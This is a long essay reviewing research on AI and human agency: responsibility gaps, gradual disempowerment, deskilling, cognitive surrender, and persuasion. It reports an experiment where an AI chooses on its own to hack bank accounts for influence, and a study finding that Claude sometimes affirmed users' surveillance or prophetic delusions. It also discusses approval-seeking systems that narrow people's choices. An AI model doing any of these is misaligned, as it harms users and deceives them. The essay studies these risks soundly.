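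In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee or control everything a learning machine does. Matthias thought society would have to ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. If people also treat the machine as an agent, its makers and users may find it easier to blame the machine.

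*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a study in which about 160 people rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame when an AI hacked bank accounts. In one version of the story, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI also sets the goal itself, because it wants influence.

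| What the AI decides | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the means, but this user had also done something far more innocent than order a crime. Their blame for the user hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well, so the experiment is weak evidence that a machine's agency by itself excuses people. When the story included the developer, participants held the developer highly responsible for causing the loss, and held the user less responsible but the AI no less. By contrast, in an earlier study by Joo, which Carro and Lagnado cite, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

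One party can become more responsible for a harm without another becoming less so. If a man hires someone to burn down his shop, both are guilty, and the arsonist's freedom to refuse does not make the owner any less guilty. The law can also make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault, as it often does with the owners of dangerous animals. A similar rule for AI agents would ensure that somebody compensated the victims, though it wouldn't make anyone blameworthy for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

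A person also does not necessarily lose agency by getting something else to act for her. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this proxy agency, and Engen and colleagues apply the idea to machines. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to take her to the station has still got herself there, and the same is true if the taxi drives itself. She would lose control if she could not change the destination or make the taxi stop, but that depends on how the company designed it, not on whether it counts as an agent.

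Chai and Railton expect responsibility to stay with producers and users for now, but they think this will become harder to defend, for example when a self-driving car that has passed every safety test causes a crash while the person on board is taking proper care. They suggest that the law could penalise the AI itself by limiting its resources or freedom, since the law already holds companies accountable even though a company has no single mind. In practice, it would be difficult to identify the AI involved, because the program runs partly on distant computers and the developer may have replaced it by the time of the trial.

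Treating something as an agent can also shield people from liability, as it does with companies. The law lets a company own property and owe money in its own name, and if it fails, its shareholders usually lose only what they invested. Legislators limited shareholders' losses to encourage investment. If they let AI agents hold money and owe debts in the same way, an owner could put very little money in an agent's account, and people harmed by the agent might have nobody else to sue.

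## The argument that people will be replaced and left to watch

An employer who replaces a clerk with software needs to know only whether the software does the job, and the clerk loses her job whether or not the software is an agent. People could therefore lose influence to machines that have no intentions of their own, and writers predicted something similar long before electronic computers existed.

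### Older predictions

In notebooks from 1857 and 1858, now known as the *Grundrisse*, Karl Marx described a factory in which machines make the goods and the worker steps aside to become the "watchman and regulator" of the process. He thought that if machines cut necessary work to a minimum, people could spend the time saved on art and science, provided the gains did not all go to the machines' owners.

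In the country described in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar had argued that machines were evolving far faster than people, who already spent their lives feeding and tending them. Another scholar had argued that machines were extra limbs, so that a man with a spade had a longer forearm. The Erewhonians sided with the first scholar and destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years.

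In a talk in 1951, Turing said he thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, partly because they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in the novel *Erewhon*, but said little about how this would happen.

### The argument in steps

The modern argument explains how people might lose control without any machine trying to take it.

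1. In more and more roles, machines come to do the work as well as people.
2. They do it more cheaply or faster.
3. Competition punishes companies, governments and individuals who keep people in those roles.
4. Institutions stop depending on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
5. People lose the collective influence that this dependence gave them.

Suppose two competing haulage companies each charge £100 for a load that costs them £95. One replaces its planners with software, which saves it £8 a load, and cuts its price to £92. It still makes £5 a load, but the other company would lose £3 by matching the price. Its owner may want to keep her planners, but she will probably have to replace them or close.

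This pressure is weaker where everyone must follow the same rule. If the law requires two pilots in every cockpit, no airline can undercut the others by removing one. Courts also don't lose cases to a faster court in the next town. Governments could extend such rules to many other roles, but they compete with one another, and a country that keeps people in its factories or army may fear falling behind one that doesn't.

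The move from the fourth step to the fifth is more open to dispute, because people also have votes and property, which do not obviously depend on anyone needing their work.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument. They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working roughly in their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

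In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and she buys it with money she earns from her own work. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would reach people, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

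Employers would have reasons to switch besides price. They can copy a program in minutes, while a new employee may need years of training. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to people and mostly not to software. Expecting replacement could also make it more likely. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't train as a translator, and an agency that would have preferred a person may then be unable to find one.

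Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's total income triples. People can buy three times as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of all income has fallen to 15 per cent and AI-run businesses direct most of the rest. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if those businesses outbid them for land and energy, so that they can't afford food or heating even though the economy looks rich.

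Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and even consume culture would weaken this check on harmful beliefs. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and these became part of the text that later models learn from. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

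States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education because they needed skilled workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped make both countries democratic within two generations. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes are often less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI companies. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons and surveillance could remove that check.

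Economic, cultural and political losses could also reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and then profit from the weaker rules that result. Remedies can backfire too. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people avoid poverty but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

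How far such feedback goes depends on how strong it is. Suppose that every loss of influence over the economy causes a loss $a$ times as large over the state, and that every loss over the state causes one $b$ times as large over the economy. An initial economic loss $L$ then grows to

$$L\,(1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots) = \frac{L}{1-ab}, \qquad \text{if } ab < 1.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, an initial loss of 10 units grows to about 13. If both are 0.9, it grows to about 53, and if their product is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Kulveit and colleagues describe many links between institutions but do not quantify them, so their account shows how a runaway loss could happen but not that it is likely.

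### How an obedient AI could narrow people's choices

Making each AI system do what its user wants would not necessarily prevent any of this. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that obedience can itself deplete human agency, which they define as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the means to achieve them.

An obedient system picks the action it expects its user to approve of. But what she approves of depends partly on what the system has shown her, so it can win her approval either by satisfying her wishes or by making them easier to satisfy. For example, a viewer who likes only detective series is easier to please than one who also likes opera and documentaries. The system can narrow her tastes without intending to, just by adopting habits that raise her approval.

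Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should count agency separately from approval. For each possible action $a$, it would add up

$$\text{expected approval}(a) + \sum_i u_i\, f(g_i),$$

where $f(g_i)$ is the value that goal $i$ would have for the person after the action. The weight $u_i$ is 1 unless that value has fallen, in which case it becomes a penalty. With a severe enough penalty, no gain in approval could make up for the loss of a goal.

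They illustrated the problem with simulations. In the simplest, a person chose at random among four options that paid 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent respectively, so each was worth one point on average. But a program that learned from the results rated them best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, because lucky and unlucky runs moved its estimates of the riskier options further.

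In a later simulation, random influences changed how much the person valued four equally rewarding options, and she mostly went on choosing among all of them. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable to her and slightly raised its value. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 choices one option displaced the others. Giving the AI only her original values reduced the effect without preventing it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved her range of choices.

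A nudge this small can outweigh random changes because it always pushes in the same direction. Random steps partly cancel, so 10,000 steps of one unit typically leave a value about 100 units from where it started. A steady push of 1/200 of a unit per step adds up to 50 units in that time, and after a million steps it would be five times as large as the typical random movement. The simulation also includes feedback, because each nudge makes the AI more likely to recommend the same option again.

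The simulation leaves out boredom, as well as the friends and rival apps that push real people in other directions. It shows that the effect is possible but does not measure how large it is, and experiments on actual users are better evidence for that. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI than without it. Mitelut and colleagues call this a loss because she has fewer goals left to pursue, though anyone who cares only about satisfaction would call it a success.

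(*When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, which describes another simulation, also warns of shrinking human agency. But all the agents in it were artificial, so it could not measure any change in people's agency.)

### Where seeming human matters

Seeming human matters most in roles that fail when people realise a machine is filling them. A fake supporter in a political campaign is useless once readers spot it, and some people would leave an online companion if they learned it was a program. In these roles, better imitation makes it easier to replace people, while labelling AI or asking for proof of personhood can slow that replacement.

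Most roles aren't like this, as the combine harvester and the loan program show. Employers often want machines for the ways they differ from people, such as working all night or running as a thousand identical copies. A law requiring every machine to identify itself as a machine would not help the bank officer whom the loan program replaced.

Human-likeness therefore matters to the argument mainly in culture and politics, where machines that pass as people could change what the public believes and whom it trusts. Call-centre work and music are intermediate cases. Callers may want to speak to a sympathetic person but are usually satisfied if they get a refund, and listeners may care who wrote a song or may only want background music.

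### Call centres

Call-centre work is a natural place to look for replacement because much of it is conversation. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

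The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Of the workers there who moved to other jobs, only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half took other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

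The Philippines has done better. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This is consistent with a worldwide fall, because companies can cut jobs in rich countries and send some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest part of the decline.

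Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, has another explanation, which Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because they made its power cheaper. Slok thinks that AI has similarly made customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. But demand has to grow a great deal to protect jobs once AI handles many calls alone. If customers make $Q$ calls, AI deals with a share $s$ of them, and each worker handles $p$ of the rest, the number of workers is

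$$N = \frac{Q\,(1-s)}{p}.$$

A study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If AI only assists, the number of calls must rise by 15 per cent to keep everyone employed. If AI also handles half the calls alone, the number must rise to 2.3 times the original, and if it handles nine in ten, to 11.5 times. Jevons's effect could therefore explain growing employment at first and still fail to prevent a collapse later.

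Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model with the same pattern, in which wages rise at first, as machines take over some tasks, but collapse before machines can do all of them. Good employment figures from an early stage are therefore weak evidence against the argument. However, the argument can't be tested unless its supporters say what would count against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to labour, the share that goes to AI, and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI. If the labour share stayed near 60 per cent for decades while AI did more and more work, that would seriously weaken the argument.

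So far, the call-centre figures partly support the early steps of the argument. Machines can do some of the work at lower cost, and employers are responding. TP, one of the largest operators, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cuts. But the industry still depends heavily on people after a 5.3 per cent fall in employment, and the figures cannot show whether those who lost their jobs also lost political influence.

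A company can also shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. The Straits Times mentions a Stanford study of American payroll records up to June 2026. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. If it did, the effects could last, because an industry that stops training beginners will eventually run short of experienced people and have another reason to use machines.

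### Music

AI now generates much of the new music uploaded to streaming services, but it makes up very little of what people listen to. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported in July 2026 that AI had generated half of all new uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the company's announcement of a new filter (Wendel, 2026).

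Even that figure overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because somebody had programmed bots to play them in order to collect royalties. If that rate still held, people listening to AI tracks would account for between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. The fraud is also a crude version of the culture that Kulveit and colleagues predict, in which machines are both the producers and the audience.

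AI tracks make up half of uploads but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Part of this gap would exist for any new music, because most new human recordings also find few listeners and streams include decades of old favourites. A fairer test would compare human and AI tracks uploaded in the same week. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026. The low share of streams therefore reflects the company's decision as well as listeners' tastes, and another service could decide differently.

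Listeners do not seem to avoid AI music by recognising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covered 9,000 people in eight countries and found that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's records suggest that 57 per cent do have some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31 per cent would have AI music in their playlists while thinking they had none. Some AI tracks have evidently got into playlists by sounding human, but that has not been enough to replace musicians.

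### Slow institutions and organised resistance

One objection is that institutions change too slowly for people to lose their place in them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed society greatly.

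Slow change would weaken predictions of a sudden takeover, but not the argument about gradual disempowerment. If companies take fifty years to replace people instead of ten, people may end up in the same position. The extra forty years help only if people use them, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as rely on their stability. Reform has its own risk, because some of the people who slow an institution down also give the public a say in it. A planning office that replaced its hearings with an AI system would decide faster, but residents could no longer argue their case to a person.

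In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In the past, people have noticed what a technology was doing to them, disagreed about it and organised. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps provoked by the expectation of very powerful systems alone, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Such resistance would reduce $a$ and $b$ in the formula for mutual reinforcement, and could keep the losses small.

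There are already signs of resistance. American legislators have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which is aimed at jobs moving abroad, and Deezer's filter will let users exclude AI music from their searches. CBS News brought the argument to a wide audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments that profit from automation will use their power against efforts to stop it. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so people who wait until machines can do everything will probably have lost one of their best means of resisting.

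### Owners and voters

People could lose their jobs and still own the machines, as a retired couple may live on shares in companies where they never worked. But the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, so most people would gain little influence from shares unless governments spread them more widely. Shares can also provide income without much control. Someone whose pension fund owns a tiny part of 3,000 companies has almost no say in what any of them does, and would have less if AI made the companies' decisions too quickly for shareholders to follow.

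Voting looks like a stronger safeguard, because a citizen's vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs her work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their support. Norway has remained a democracy since discovering large oil fields in 1969, although oil has made governments elsewhere less accountable. These cases count against the idea that people have influence only while the economy depends on their work.

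Neither case is a complete answer, because Norway's government still needs workers, officials and soldiers, and pensioners live among younger people whose work their country depends on. No country has yet tested whether voters can still control a government that needs hardly anybody. Kulveit and colleagues think that voting might continue while AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and carry out the policies, so that a change of government would change little. That outcome depends on how much politicians delegate and whether they can check the advice, and voters could still elect people who promised to delegate less.

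### The preference for human work

Some customers want a person to have done the work, even if a machine could do it as well. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but fans still follow human tournaments. In the Deezer survey, 60 per cent of people did not want fully AI-generated tracks in the main charts alongside human ones, and 72 per cent of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended such a track. *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (송, 2026), a Korean report on the filter, mentions a survey in which 45 per cent of users wanted to screen such music out.

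People's preference for services from other people could support more jobs than it seems to. When farming became efficient, people spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on services. If machines made most goods very cheap, people might spend much of their money on live concerts, teaching and care from other people, and those workers would spend their earnings the same way.

Customers can act on a preference for human work only if they know who did the work, so indistinguishability matters more here than anywhere else in the argument. Many people evidently listen to AI music without knowing it, and a service that can get AI music more cheaply would have little reason to tell them. Customers also need money, and patients with no income will not employ many human nurses, even if they prefer them. Even a flourishing market in human concerts and care would not give people influence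 over an army or a power grid that ran without them.

### Machines that extend a person's reach

Butler's second scholar thought of a machine as a longer arm, and many people still take that view. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, Doc Searls expects human agency to prevail because it is best expressed by "humans using machines, not machines using humans". Lia DiBello points out that technology such as satellite navigation has freed people from routine thinking for more important decisions. A woman who runs a bakery alone could have AI agents handle her accounts, orders and advertising, and compete with chains that employ whole departments. She would hand over most of the actions and gain control over the result, at least while she could understand and correct what the agents did.

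The technologist Paul Saffo replies that AI systems will always work for someone, often not the user. Ride-hailing apps, he says, could serve passengers and drivers but instead work out how much more each will put up with. He expects those in charge to grant people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". Jamais Cascio, another of Pew's experts, describes a milder version in which people choose freely from a menu drawn up by a machine. He thinks little is lost if they can easily choose something that isn't on it.

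Extending everyone's reach can also leave their collective influence unchanged, or reduce it. A resident who has an AI write forty well-argued letters to the council about a new road may get her way. But if every resident does the same, the council receives so many letters that it has an AI summarise them, and a letter someone spent an evening writing by hand counts for no more than the rest.

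## What relying on AI does to people's own judgement and skill

Institutions may take decades to stop depending on people, if they ever do. Any loss of personal control should appear sooner, because hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots what to think, write and do. An hour-long experiment can show that people rely on an AI while they have it, but researchers can only show that people have lost judgement or skill by taking the AI away and testing them again, which few have done.

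### Cognitive surrender

Someone who uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill hands over the arithmetic but keeps the judgement. She decides what to calculate, and if her share of a £90 meal comes out at £900, she knows she pressed a wrong key. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts it with cognitive surrender, which is accepting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. The difference lies in how people use a tool. If the diner accepted the £900 without question, she would be surrendering to the calculator. A lawyer who checks every case a chatbot cites has only offloaded the search.

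Shaw and Nave tested people on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

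People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers, because people often make the same mistakes unaided. Those working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done equally badly without it, it led them away from a right answer in about a quarter of the cases where it was wrong. Some of them may also have read the explanation carefully and missed the flaw, which would be poor scrutiny rather than surrender.

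On these figures, people would solve more puzzles with a chatbot than alone as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But people's results then come to depend on a system whose errors they mostly don't catch.

Money and feedback made people less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but didn't stop them from doing so. In an online experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. But they solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had no chatbot. Because the same people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't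 show which helped. In another experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but had no clear effect on how well they told good advice from bad.

These effects may be temporary, and nobody has shown that they last. Shaw and Nave measured what people did while they had a chatbot available, but did not test whether those people reasoned worse a week later.

### Saying "I don't know"

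People can also keep control of their judgement by declining to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong.

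People declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines.

In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with the AI declined just 2 per cent of the questions and got 17 per cent right, losing about 6 cents a question. Those without it lost less than 3 cents. Reminding people of the money before every question made them ask the AI less often, but those with the AI still declined only 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for those without it.

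The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. In ordinary use chatbots are right much more often, and someone with a good source of answers has less reason to say "I don't know". Several leading models answered most of these questions correctly when the researchers tried them. The experiments therefore do not measure how often AI misleads people. They show that having an AI's answer available can make people give an answer instead of saying "I don't know", even when the AI is wrong. The researchers did not test whether this effect lasts beyond the session.

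### Whether people feel a loss of control

People in both sets of experiments became more confident when they had access to an AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence rose from 65 to 77 per cent, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the confidence of participants with no money at stake rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while their share of right answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Confidence in an answer differs from a sense of agency, however, since a patient can be sure that his doctor is right while knowing that he didn't make the diagnosis himself.

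Psychologists measure the sense of agency directly, by asking people how much control they felt, and indirectly, through an illusion of timing called intentional binding. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key that sounded a tone a quarter of a second later, and use a fast clock hand to judge when each event happened. People judged the press and the tone to be about 60 milliseconds closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, people judged the twitch and the tone to be further apart than they were.

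In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people avoid collisions in a flight simulator while an autopilot took over different amounts of the task. The more the autopilot did, the less control people reported and the weaker their binding was, so in this experiment their sense of control fell along with their actual control. But David Coyle and colleagues found in the same year that a computer could help steer a mouse pointer to its target without weakening people's binding, as long as the help was mild. A machine may therefore take over part of an action before the person notices any change.

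People can also feel in control when they aren't. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people moved a pointer together over pictures of objects. One of them was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the pointer to stop on a particular object. The other person was more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they had heard the object's name a few seconds earlier. Intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they were, is not a reliable guide to control either. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found about as much binding when people only watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves, which suggests that binding partly reflects the expectation that one event causes another.

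These experiments concern single movements and last a few seconds. How much control someone feels over a pointer is weak evidence of whether they would feel a loss of control if a chatbot made most of their decisions for a year. A 2024 study of writing by Fiona Draxler and colleagues comes closer. People who had an AI write their postcards felt little ownership of the text but often presented themselves as its authors, apparently aware that the AI had done the work. All these results concern feelings at the time, and none shows that automation permanently weakens people's sense of agency.

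### Practice and learning in mathematics

Students are a better group for studying lasting effects, because schools regularly test them without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by moving things on the screen.

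After ChatGPT's release, college students spent steadily less time on word problems relative to graph problems, with a fall of 26.9 per cent after eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 per cent in high school and 9.0 per cent in middle school, and researchers found no fall among ten-year-olds. Students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised ones, which makes it unlikely that they had simply become quicker at mathematics.

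The researchers then looked at questions that the program had set at random in supervised placement tests. The odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems over the same period. If students used to get 60 per cent of the questions right, that fall would bring them down to about 53 per cent. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent.

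Nobody recorded which students used AI, and the 2025 students were different people from the 2020 students, so this is a correlation, though it was carefully tested. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain why supervised and unsupervised results moved in opposite directions. But chatbots could have raised the unsupervised scores while something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, lowered the supervised ones. If AI is the cause, these students failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, and they could presumably still learn it.

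An experiment supports the idea that AI was at least part of the cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students and gave some of them GPT-4 during mathematics practice. These students scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that everyone took without it. The AI was assigned at random, so it must have caused the difference, though the experiment covered only one term. Other students used a version instructed to give hints and withhold answers. They did even better in practice than the first group, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

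A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning. In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported that physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor at home as from a class on the same material, and usually took less time. The students took their tests straight after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

### Doctors who work with AI

Doctors had skills before AI arrived that they could lose by relying on it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease and its treatment, cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which such systems, while switched on, raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by a fifth and cut missed adenomas by 55 per cent.

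Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 but used it only on certain days. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in three months afterwards. If AI raised that lower rate by a fifth, as it did in the trials, the rate would reach about 27 per cent, slightly below the doctors' rate before AI was introduced.

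This too is a correlation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling, and notes that the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change. It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of 27 years' experience lost their skill within a few months. They may instead have got used to the marks on the screen and looked less carefully without them. The effect might then pass if the clinics removed the AI for good, but the study didn't test this.

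A later prospective trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on 5,013 examinations by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. AI raised the inexperienced doctors' rate of finding polyps from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. When they worked without it again, their rate was 36.3 per cent, which could be a small lasting gain or chance. The experienced doctors' rate did not clearly change. With only 13 doctors, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence inconsistent. Nobody can yet say with confidence that working with AI makes doctors permanently worse at this task.

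### Personal matters in conversations with Claude

A person can lose a skill without losing control over her life. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation still gets where she wants to go. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could move her in any of these directions.

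The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, had an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common problem rated severe was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that ordinary coincidences proved they were under surveillance. In others, it agreed that they were prophets or gods.

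Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health or society, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. (These figures include moderate cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.076 per cent.) Some users had Claude write every message in a courtship and tell them to wait three or four hours before sending the next one. Some users later regretted sending such messages, with remarks like "it wasn't me", though a suitor who gets the marriage he wanted may not feel disempowered.

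The study measures risk more than harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that did not fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates could be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice. The ratings are also rough. The AI model's ratings were within one level of the human raters' in over 95 per cent of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so some cases rated "severe" may be moderate.

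The rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe cases were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have nearly a one-in-three chance of at least one severe case that year. More probably, a small number of vulnerable people have many such conversations. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't tell how cases were distributed among people or whether anyone's false belief lasted.

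Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to others. This is the danger Mitelut and colleagues described, in which a system that seeks approval reduces people's control because they like what it does. Developers who train a chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but perhaps only because different people were giving ratings.

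### Persuasion by experts and by chatbots

A person's judgement is also less her own if someone else can change it at will. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade people better than humans can. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers.

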